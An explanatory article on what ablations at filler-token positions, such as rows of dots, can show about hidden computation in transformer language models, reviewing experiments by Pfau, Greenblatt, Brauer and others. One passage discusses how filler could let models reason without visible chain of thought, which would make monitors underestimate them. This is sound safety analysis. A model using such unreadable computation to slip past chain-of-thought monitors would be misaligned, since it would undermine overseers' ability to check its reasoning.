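# What ablation results can and cannot show about hidden computation in language models

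## Token positions, filler tokens and what an ablation does

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a trained neural network and observing how its output changes. Researchers who work on language models often do this at particular positions in the text. For example, they might erase the model's internal state at a row of dots between a question and its answer, and find that the model then gets more questions wrong. The model may have been working on the questions at the dots, but the same drop in accuracy can have other causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these models move information around.

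### Positions, layers and the cache

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token's place in the sequence is its token position, and the model applies the same stack of layers at every position. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers.

At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have written so far, and it does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays available to later layers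 unless one of them deletes it. The vector is also large, up to tens of thousands of numbers in big models, so it has room for information about other tokens. For example, the residual stream at a filler dot can hold the name of a chemical element from thirty tokens earlier.

Each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time, and attention, which carries information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position i with a "key" vector at each position j it can attend to, and turns the comparisons into weights A(i, j) that sum to one over j. It then sums A(i, j) · v(j) over all j, where v(j) is the "value" vector at j, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at i. In a decoder-only model, A(i, j) is zero whenever j comes after i, so a position receives information only from itself and earlier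 positions.

Because of this rule, no later token can alter what the model has computed at an earlier position. The keys and values there need computing only once, and the software that runs the model stores them in the KV cache. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) explains that this avoids redundant computation while the model generates text token by token. The cache is convenient for studying filler because everything an earlier position contributes to a later one goes through its keys and values. A layer's keys and values come from the residual stream as it enters that layer, so whatever the last layer writes at a position never reaches later positions through attention. The model uses it only to predict the next token.

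### Filler adds width

Filler tokens are tokens, such as dots or counting numbers, that an experimenter places between the question and the answer and keeps the same for every question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that also includes "Lorem ipsum" or a repetition of the question, as long as the string takes little computation to produce and comes before a token that takes more. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses the narrower kind. Its prompts consist of a question, then the filler, then the word "Answer:". One of its questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon (74 + 6 = 80).

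Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, carry no information about the task, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The model runs all its layers at every dot, and because the dots come after the question, the attention heads there can read the question. The answer position can then read the activations at the dots. If the question takes up 100 tokens and the filler another 100, the model has twice as many positions at which to compute before it must answer. A commenter on Kshitij Sachan's LessWrong post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) argued that filler should always be neutral or harmful, because a fixed string can neither tell the model anything about the task nor store work in progress. The second reason is true of the tokens but not of the activations at their positions.

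It is less obvious why a model trained on ordinary text would do anything useful at a dot. Sachan suggested that this could be a by-product of training. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at the current position and at all the earlier positions that fed into the prediction. Models thus learn to compute at one position what they may need at a later one, and they might do some of this at filler tokens too. Whether they do depends on the model. Filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, but *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of maths problems from 45% to 51%.

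Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an example of work that extra positions could do. For 480 and 390, Euclid's method divides 480 by 390, leaving a remainder of 90, then divides 390 by 90, leaving 30, then divides 90 by 30, leaving 0, so the answer is 30. Each division needs the result of the one before. Sachan described a cruder method that a transformer could run across filler tokens. An early layer assigns one candidate divisor to each filler position. A middle layer tests, at all positions at once, whether the candidate divides both numbers. A later layer collects the results and returns the largest candidate that passed. This method is inefficient and would need a few hundred positions for this pair, but the number of sequential steps stays small however large the numbers get.

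### Filler does not add depth

The model computes a state for each token position at each layer. The state at a position after layer 10 depends on the states after layer 9 at that position and earlier ones, and those depend on states after layer 8. Any path from the question to the answer therefore passes through each layer only once, whichever positions it includes. Adding a hundred filler dots creates many more paths, but all of them pass through the same number of layers, so filler adds parallel width but no serial depth.

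Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument exact. They treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path from input to output. The model's depth is the smallest such count among all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. *Opaque* serial depth counts only the stretches between points a person could read, such as written tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 4370 + 8 · log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. Filler that doubles a prompt from 100 tokens to 200 raises this bound only from about 4,423 to about 4,431. The bound rises slightly because attention has to add up values from more positions, and a longer sum takes a few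 more steps.

Filler can help even with problems that involve sequential steps. If a model can spread the lookup of an atomic number over several positions and finish it in fewer layers, it has more layers left for the addition. A model can also use extra positions in place of extra layers when there are few possible intermediate results. Instead of computing x before taking the next step, it can take the next step for every possible value of x in parallel and later keep the result that fits. The computation this requires grows quickly. Filler cannot help if even the method with the fewest sequential steps has more than the model can fit into its layers.

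Written chain of thought, in which the model spells out its reasoning before it answers, works differently. At the top of the stack the model picks a token, and that token goes in again at the bottom, at the next position. Information that took 96 layers to produce can then pass through another 96. A hundred tokens of reasoning allow a path up to a hundred times as long as a single pass, although each trip from top to bottom has to squeeze through one token. For a standard transformer this is the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones. When the prompt supplies the dots, the model's own predictions at those positions go nowhere. If the model writes the dots itself, they do go back in, but a dot that would have been the same for every question brings nothing with it. (A model that varied the *number* of dots with the question could pass a little information that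 way.)

If the dots come before the question, the model cannot process the question at the dots, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The activations at the dots are therefore identical whatever the question is. Brauer and colleagues tried this order and found no gain on their tasks, as expected from the architecture.

Some newer designs break the rule about depth. Latent reasoning models feed a hidden-state vector, a "latent thought", back in as input where a chain of thought would have a written token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a model's opaque depth as the depth of one pass times the number of latent steps. For a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, the multiplier is the number of loops. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (MBaert,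 2026) points out a less obvious way for depth to grow in looped models. If a model makes ten loops per token but its cache has room for only five, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The first loop at the next token can then read the output of the sixth loop at the previous token, so opaque depth grows with every token, including every dot. The claim that filler adds no serial depth is true of ordinary transformers, so whether it applies to a given model depends on that model's design.

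### What an ablation does

Ablation in neural networks takes its logic from brain research. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes and colleagues, 2019) modelled its experiments on studies in which researchers damage neural tissue in a controlled way and test what the brain can still do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a lesion impairs a behaviour, researchers assume that the damaged region helps to produce it. In a language model, the experimenter creates the lesion by overwriting activations while the model runs, using zeros, an average or values from another input. The weights don't change, so the experimenter can undo the damage at once and repeat it on thousands of questions. The target may be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer; in the experiments discussed here, it is everything the model has computed at certain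 token positions. Many machine-learning papers instead use "ablation study" to mean a test showing that a new component improves a design, and *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes that use from the neuroscientific one. Geiger and colleagues observe that an ablation in the neuroscientific sense can address whether a model uses some concept, but does not characterise how.

### The exchange under Sachan's post

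That limit came up in 2023, in the comments on Sachan's post. Sachan, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had tested several models with filler and found that only GPT-4 seemed to benefit, mainly on school maths problems. Readers suggested explanations that involved no computation at the filler positions. The odd-looking text might have disrupted habits GPT-4 had picked up when OpenAI fine-tuned it on human feedback, or it might have sent the question to different "experts", the subnetworks among which some models divide their work. Sachan doubted the first explanation because GPT-3.5 had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning and showed no gain, and the second because it would be surprising if training had routed ordinary maths problems so badly.

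Another reader proposed an experiment for a model whose internals researchers can access: replace the activations at the filler positions in one question with those from another, and see whether performance falls. This would now be called resample ablation. Sachan had already considered it, and argued that a fall would not necessarily mean the model was using the filler for extra computation, because the model could copy the relevant details of the problem into the filler positions and "solve it there".

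The reply is that the model may be doing real work at the filler positions, but the swap doesn't show that this work is extra. In the tungsten question, a model without filler might look up 74 and 6 and add them at the end of the question and at the answer position. With filler, it might do the same lookups and addition at the dots. Overwriting the dots with activations from a question about gold and silver would then probably make the answer wrong, even though the dots had added nothing to what the model could do. Testing whether the work is extra requires comparing the same model with and without filler. The swap compares intact filler with corrupted filler, and a model that has come to depend on the dots in a given run can't go back and do the work somewhere else.

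Later measurements suggest that the worry is realistic. Brauer and colleagues measured how much of the answer position's attention goes to the question in DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model. Without filler, the share peaks at 15.8% in layer 40. With filler, it drops to 3–4% in the same layer, while the filler receives 13% when there are ten dots and 18% when there are a hundred. Attention shares do not show what information moves or whether the model transforms it. But if the answer position now gets much of its information about the question through the dots, damaging them should hurt performance whether or not adding them ever helped.

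This difference matters to people who monitor AI systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a common safeguard in which one AI model reviews another model's actions, along with the reasoning text that the second model writes to plan them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring and warns that the opportunity may be fragile. Such monitoring works best when a model cannot do the hard parts of a task without writing them down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore uses a model's ability to solve problems *without* a chain of thought as one of two rough proxies for how well monitoring will work, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they get more capable. If filler only gives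 a model another place to do what it would have done anyway, a row of dots in a transcript hides no more than an immediate answer does. But if filler lets the model solve problems that it could otherwise solve only by writing out the steps, it makes the model more capable without adding any reasoning to read, and a monitor that relies only on the model's performance when answering immediately will underestimate it.

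## Four explanations of why a position matters, and what each predicts

Sachan's objection to the swapping experiment raises two possibilities. The model might only copy "tungsten" and "carbon" to the dots and do the lookups and the addition at the answer position, or it might do all of that work at the dots without any benefit. Showing that the dots hold more than copied information rules out only the first possibility.

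A position can therefore matter for at least four reasons: a generic effect, storage, displaced computation and added computation.

### The four explanations

A *generic effect* is a change in performance that extra tokens cause regardless of the question. They may alter how attention heads distribute their weight, shift the position number at which the model answers, or nudge it towards a different answer format. In a well-known example from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B's KV cache to save memory. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, it was 5.40, and when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. The model needed tokens at those positions, but their content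 made little difference. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, a head must still put its weight somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first tokens, which are known as attention sinks.

Attention weights alone don't show that a sink is empty. Some researchers think of sinks as null positions and others as staging areas where the model stores information for later, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that both views predict the same measurements. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) looked for content directly in three fairly small models using probes, simple predictors that take activations as input. At the positions with the most attention, probes for the topic of the text did no better than chance. The positions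 where the probes succeeded received about a thousandth as much attention.

Generic effects can also lower performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models performed between 13.9% and 85% worse as their inputs grew longer, even though they could still retrieve all the relevant information. Performance dropped even when the extra text was only whitespace.

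*Storage* means that a position holds information from elsewhere, while the work on that information happens at other positions. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found something close to this in Llama-3-8B on sums such as A + B + C. For almost half of the model's layers, they replaced the activations at each token with an average over many other problems that had the same token in the same place. Each number's position then carried its own value but nothing about the other numbers. They let the last token read the others in just two layers and made it finish alone. This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solves, so the other positions need only supply the numbers. (The result does not hold for all arithmetic. On A − B + C the figure was 31%.)

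*Displaced computation* is work that the model does at a position but would have done equally well elsewhere if the position had been absent. Inspecting the activations in a normal run isn't enough to identify it, because the definition depends on what the model would have done without that position. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, the full model may do some of the adding before the last token, but any such work is displaced because the model can add almost as well when it does all the adding at the last token.

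*Added computation* is work at a position that lets the model solve problems it could not solve without that position. Of the four explanations, only this one means that the model does more reasoning because the position is there.

### An invented example

A hypothetical model answers questions of the form A1 + A2, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. It gets 70% of them right with a row of dots before the answer, whichever explanation is true. In one test, the experimenter removes the dots and asks the same questions again. In the other, the experimenter keeps the dots but resamples their activations from a question about gold and silver.

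If the effect is generic, the dots might simply make the model more likely to reply with a bare number. Without them, it often starts a sentence that the grader marks as wrong, so accuracy drops to 40%. Resampling does not affect accuracy, because dots that follow one question encourage a bare number just as much as dots that follow another.

Under storage, the dots hold the names of the elements. Removing them leaves accuracy at 70%, because the answer position can read the names from the question. Resampling lowers accuracy because the answer position now reads gold and silver from the dots and computes 79 + 47 = 126. Under displacement, the model does the whole calculation at the dots. Without them, it does the same calculation at the answer position, so accuracy again stays at 70%. After resampling, the answer position receives the sum, 126, already computed.

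Under the added-computation explanation, the dots might let the model finish the two lookups in fewer layers, leaving enough layers for the addition. Without dots, the model often runs out of layers, and accuracy is 40%. Resampling lowers accuracy here too, because the results at the dots then come from a different question.

| Explanation | Dots intact | Dots removed | Dots resampled from another question |
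|---|---|---|---|
| Generic effect | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Storage | 70% | 70% | below 70% |
| Displaced computation | 70% | 70% | below 70% |
| Added computation | 70% | 40% | below 70% |

Removal distinguishes added computation and the generic effect from storage and displacement. It can't distinguish added computation from the generic effect, because accuracy drops to 40% under both. Resampling can, because only the generic effect survives it, but it gives the same result for storage, displacement and added computation. Together, the tests distinguish every pair of explanations except storage and displacement.

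The size of the accuracy drop after resampling does little to distinguish the explanations, because it depends on how much information the answer position still gets directly from the question, and that could vary under any of them.

The attention sinks match the generic row fairly well. Removing the first four tokens ruined the model's predictions, but replacing them with line breaks left the predictions almost unchanged.

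### Mixtures that imitate added computation

The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true, but more than one may be true of a real model. Suppose the dots make the model more likely to answer with a bare number, which raises accuracy from 40% to 70%, and the answer position also picks up the names of the elements from the dots. Removing the dots returns accuracy to 40% because bare numbers become less likely again. Resampling them lowers accuracy because the answer position no longer gets the right names. These results match the table's row for added computation, even though the model did no arithmetic at the dots and none elsewhere that it could not have done without them. A generic effect combined with displaced computation would produce the same results.

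Attention masking can help to distinguish these two explanations. The experimenter stops the dots from attending to the question but lets the answer position attend to both. If the gain came from added computation, the model can no longer do that work at the dots, and accuracy should fall to about 40%. If it came from storage plus a generic effect, accuracy should stay near 70%, because the dots still encourage a bare number and the answer position can get the names from the question. Resampling can't show this difference because it puts *wrong* information at the dots, whereas masking only keeps the right information out. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, on one multiplication task, the uplift remained when the filler could attend to none of the earlier text, so in that setting it could not have come from work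 on the question at the filler.

A gain that survives the block is more informative than one that disappears, because accuracy can fall even if the dots were only storage. The model may have come to rely on the dots for the names and may not go back to the question for them. The mask may also disrupt the model by itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured this effect for a harsher mask, which hid filler from the model entirely while the other tokens kept their position numbers. With 32,000 tokens of filler, retrieval accuracy was 96–99% when the filler was visible and 48–54% when it was hidden. The suggested cause is the long gap in position numbers, which does not occur in training. Blocking the dots from the question leaves no such gap for the answer position, so it may well do less damage, but it could still do some.

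The experimenter also has to block any punctuation or line break between the question and the dots. Models can gather information about a passage at such tokens, so information about the question could still reach the dots through them.

Mixtures can hide added computation too. If computation at the dots lets the model solve an extra 10% of the questions but the longer prompt makes it fail on another 10%, accuracy is the same with and without dots. Resampling still lowers accuracy, so the results look like storage or displacement.

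### Where the sum first appears

Storage and displacement differ in where the model does the adding, which neither removal nor resampling measures. The masking test can't distinguish them either, since under both explanations the answer position can compute the answer by itself. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to find where the sum, 80, first appears. Under storage, it first appears at the answer position, while under displacement, it first appears at a dot, in a layer early enough for the answer position to read it. If it appears at a dot only in the last few layers, later positions have little or no chance to use it.

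Brauer and colleagues looked for such values with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer to see which tokens score highest. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly without filler, the sum showed up strongly at the answer position. With filler, the two atomic numbers appeared at different dots, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. The lookups therefore seem to happen at the dots, but it is less clear whether the addition does, because the sum appears so late.

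A probe trained to find the sum can succeed even when the model has added nothing. A linear probe multiplies the numbers in an activation vector by fixed weights and adds them up, so if a dot holds 74 and 6 separately, in a form the probe can read, the probe can add them itself and output 80. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in a footnote to *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that they avoided this by probing for sin(10x), where x is a random input number. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear probe could not have worked out sin(10x) from x. For the element questions, the remainder when the sum is divided by 7 would be a safer target than the sum.

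Another approach is to change what the model should conclude while keeping the facts the same. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule, such as that they may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and a fact, such as that the order's status is "shipped". When Li updated only the cached keys and values for the status, the models kept acting on the old status, because they had already drawn the conclusion at later positions in the prompt, mostly punctuation and line breaks. To check that these positions held a conclusion and not just a copy of the status, Li kept the status the same and changed one token of the rule to reverse the correct decision. Transplanting the activations from the later positions carried over nearly all of the reversal, while transplanting those at the changed token carried over almost none of it.

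For the element questions, the equivalent donor question would be tungsten *minus* carbon. If the dots hold only 74 and 6, a transplant from the donor leaves the answer at 80, because the model is still answering a question with "plus" in it. If the dots hold the result, the answer should move towards 68.

The dots might instead hold a copy of the word "minus". Similarly, the later positions in Li's experiment could have held a copy of the changed token, though Li has further evidence that makes this less likely. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, a probe could read the conclusion at the later prompt positions about twelve layers before the position that makes the decision settled on its answer. But this only shows that the models reach a conclusion early. Testing whether that work is displaced or added would require removing the punctuation and line breaks to see whether the decisions got worse.

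### Boundary cases

Storage and computation are not sharply distinct, because copying is a computation. To copy "tungsten" to a dot, an attention head has to select it from among the other tokens, and it transforms what it reads. The dot might receive the name, a few facts about the metal, or its atomic number, 74.

The four labels are more useful when applied to a particular step of the task than to a whole position. The tungsten question has two lookups and an addition. If the model finds 74 and 6 at the dots and adds them at the answer position, the dots store the inputs to the addition, but the lookups also happen there. Those lookups may be displaced or added computation. The claim that "the model computes at the filler positions" is hard to test unless the step is specified.

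A second copy of the question, which *Let's Think Dot by Dot* counts as filler, is a different kind of boundary case. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that repeats, like counting, raise accuracy on maths problems. But repetition also lets the model process the text again with more information. When a prompt gives a long passage followed by a question, the model has to process the passage without access to the question. When the whole prompt is repeated, the model can process the second copy of the passage with the question already available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason repetition should help, and reports that it won 47 of 70 tests and lost none.

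Repeating a prompt can add computation by the definitions above, because the model does work at the second copy that it could not do at the first. But this is not evidence that a model can use *meaningless* tokens. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the prompt tokens that are hardest to predict from their context, and it keeps most of the benefit of full repetition with 59.4% of the cache. This fits the idea that the content of the repeated tokens matters, not just their number. Repeats and dots are best treated as separate interventions, even when they raise accuracy by similar amounts.

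### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Displaced and added computation both require the model to compute something at a dot that is useful only later. Wu and colleagues studied how training could produce such behaviour and distinguished two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features at one position because they will be useful at later positions, even if they don't help predict the next token. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and these happen to be useful at later positions too. For example, registering that the subject of a sentence is plural may help a model predict both the next word and a verb ten words later.

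To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token, and let θᵢ be the weights as used at position i. (The weights are the same at every position, but the notation separates their effects.) Ordinary training uses the sum of the gradients ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs with i ≤ j. The terms with i < j reward computation at one position that improves a prediction at a later one. *Myopic* training keeps only the terms with i = j. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but its training doesn't reward preparing them for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one.

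They first built an artificial task in which it helps to prepare for later positions. Each position receives a random number x. The correct output is usually x itself, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A two-layer transformer can do this well if its first layer computes sin(10x) at every position, including those that don't need it, and its second layer adds up the results from the ten previous positions. When the sum was the correct output 30% of the time, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003. The myopic model reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. In the terms used here, the sines at the earlier positions are added computation, because one position with a single layer left can't compute ten sines accurately.

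On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with size among the Pythia models that Wu and colleagues trained, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the task matters. Models that learned to find paths encoded information about tokens well ahead, while models that learned a simple formal grammar encoded information about only the next few.

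Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to filler. They trained models to multiply, with the digits in reverse order and zeros after each number, so that 73 × 45 becomes "3 7 0 0 * 5 4 0 0". Predicting another zero takes little computation, which leaves those positions free for arithmetic. Padding the numbers to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model's performance, but the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. They think the drop is partly because attention is less able to pick out the relevant digits in a longer input. That would be a harmful generic effect, which the ordinary model would also have had to overcome. They trained a separate model for each length of padding, so the result shows what a model can learn to do with extra positions, not what an existing model does when somebody adds dots to its prompt.

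Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added an explanation that Wu and colleagues had not considered. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where it helps predict the next token, it may also compute that feature at positions where it serves no purpose. They call this *circuit sharing*. They split the training signal for a feature into a direct part (from the next token), a pre-cached part (from later positions that use the feature) and a shared part (from everything else).

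They applied this to OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model keeps track of squares even when they don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared parts were both positive. On simple children's stories, small myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. This gap is much wider than GPT-2's, although the models and texts are too different for a close comparison. Myopic training barely degraded basic grammatical features.

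Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, the features that most influenced later predictions, relative to their influence on the next one, were *less* useful for guessing upcoming tokens in advance. They take this as strong evidence that a model's look-ahead ability comes from breadcrumbs. This doesn't imply that pre-caching is rare, and they treat pre-caching and look-ahead as separate phenomena.

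Breadcrumbs can't explain much at a dot that comes before another dot, because the model can predict the next dot without knowing anything about tungsten. Circuit sharing could explain why a model that never trained with filler would look up an atomic number there, because the weights that do the lookup at the end of a question also operate at the dots. Brauer and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as they did at the answer position without filler. The calculation looked like the model's usual one spread over more positions, though the researchers caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task. The model also solved far more of these equations with filler than without, so a familiar calculation can still be an added one rather than a displaced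 one.

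## First step: show that the extra positions change performance

Before ablating anything at the dots, an experimenter should remove the dots and check whether accuracy falls. The difference in accuracy is the uplift. As in the invented example, a reliable uplift points to a generic effect, added computation or both. An ablation alone can't establish this.

The comparison takes little compute, and it works on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't access. If a thorough search finds no improvement in performance, an ablation at the dots will probably show storage or displacement at most, unless a harmful generic effect is hiding a real gain.

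### Early failures and small models that learned to use dots

The first results were discouraging. Brauer and colleagues report that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with periods and saw no benefit. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also from 2023, Sachan had models count or recite the alphabet before answering. GPT-4's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It didn't improve on number sequences, and the results for addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a trend. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 often got the filler wrong, for example by skipping a number while counting to 20, so their lack of improvement is hard to interpret. Sachan also tried the GPT-3 models on thirteen tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark and found no benefit, but later considered these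 tasks a poor choice because they mostly need steps in sequence.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* asked whether transformers can't use filler or whether these models just hadn't learned to. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13. The model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero when it sums each column separately and keeps only the last digit. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Dots suit this puzzle because each dot can add up one pair of strings, the next layer can check whether a third string brings that pair to zero, and the answer position only has to detect whether any of these checks succeeded.

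With six strings, the models learned the puzzle with or without dots. With twelve, the models with dots reached 100% accuracy. Those without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as many passes through the data. In another puzzle, the model had to count matching pairs in a list whose digits had all been shifted, and the shift appeared only at the end of the input. Accuracy was 94% with filler and 79% without it.

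Pfau and colleagues also worked out which problems filler could help with. A transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with the circuit's size growing no faster than a polynomial in that length. Filler makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so a model with polynomially many dots stays within TC⁰. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is probably outside TC⁰, so filler should not enable a transformer to do this for networks of every size.

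Within the class, filler should help with problems of the form "is there an x, a y and a z such that...?" Each "there is" or "for all" is a quantifier. With n inputs and k nested quantifiers, there are up to nᵏ combinations to check, and nᵏ filler tokens are enough to check them all, one per token, given suitable information about positions. 3SUM has three quantifiers but needs only about n² filler tokens, because attention can search for the third string without additional filler. The conjecture is that transformers without filler can't, in general, solve such problems with more than two nested quantifiers.

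To check that the dots were doing useful computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. The model reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots. In the same test on an easier version of 3SUM, which a model can learn without any dots, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy. So a model trained with dots doesn't necessarily come to need them.

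The models learned to use dots only when half of their training examples spelled out the pair sums in place of the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Training on written reasoning in which each step depended on the one before didn't help either. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, also found that training mattered. They added "pause" tokens to a model with a billion parameters and saw gains on eight tasks when the pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. These results suggested that models trained on ordinary text would get little from filler.

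### Uplift in large models

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* overturned that expectation in December 2025. Greenblatt tested models on 907 competition problems, mostly from a US middle-school contest and Hungarian school competitions, and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each. The prompt contained ten solved problems in the same format as the test problem, then the test problem, then the word "Filler:" and the numbers from 1 up to a limit. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt supplied the start of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model had to give a number immediately.

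On the arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% with no filler to 56.5% when the filler counted to 30 and 58.7% when it counted to 100, then fell to 55.5% at 1,000. If the filler had only indicated what kind of answer to give, counting to 30 would probably have worked about as well as counting to 100, though some other generic effects could also grow with length. On the competition problems, giving Opus 4.5 five copies of the problem raised its accuracy about as much as filler did. Repeats helped weaker models more reliably than filler. They raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 31.6% to 35.8% on the competition problems, while filler raised it only to 32.7%, a gain that could be due to chance.

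Greenblatt then tested questions that chain facts together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" This question has two hops because the model must find the age before the element. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), filler nearly doubled the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions.

Brauer and colleagues found uplift in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their tasks were to add a number to a fact, add two facts, name a letter in the name of a city or element, and solve a small system of equations. For the first task, they checked beforehand that the model knew each fact on its own, so that a wrong answer would not simply reflect ignorance of the fact. The gain was largest on the equations, which used nonsense names and included irrelevant lines. For example, if bec = 50 and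 cad = 2bec − 21, then cad is 79 and 2cad − 29 is 129.

Baherwani and colleagues compared thirteen models on four-digit multiplication and on a newly generated set of arithmetic expressions modelled on Greenblatt's. The table shows selected results from all four sets of experiments.

| Source | Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | 45.2% | 51.0% |
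| | Claude Opus 4 | Competition maths | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| | GPT-4o | Competition maths | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Greenblatt (2026) | Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop facts | 17% | 31% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop facts | 18% | 34% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | One fact plus a number | 54% | 72% |
| | DeepSeek V3 | Two facts added | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| | DeepSeek V3 | Letter in a name | 61% | 70% |
| | DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
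| | Kimi K2 | System of equations (easier version) | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| | GLM-5 | Multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues in effect replicated Greenblatt's arithmetic result for Opus 4.5, finding a gain of 11.2 points with their own problems where Greenblatt had found 11.9. These gains are surprising because Pfau and colleagues had expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler. DeepSeek V3 also gained nine points on the letter task, which involves no arithmetic. This is evidence against Greenblatt's caution that filler might help only with arithmetic, even in word problems.

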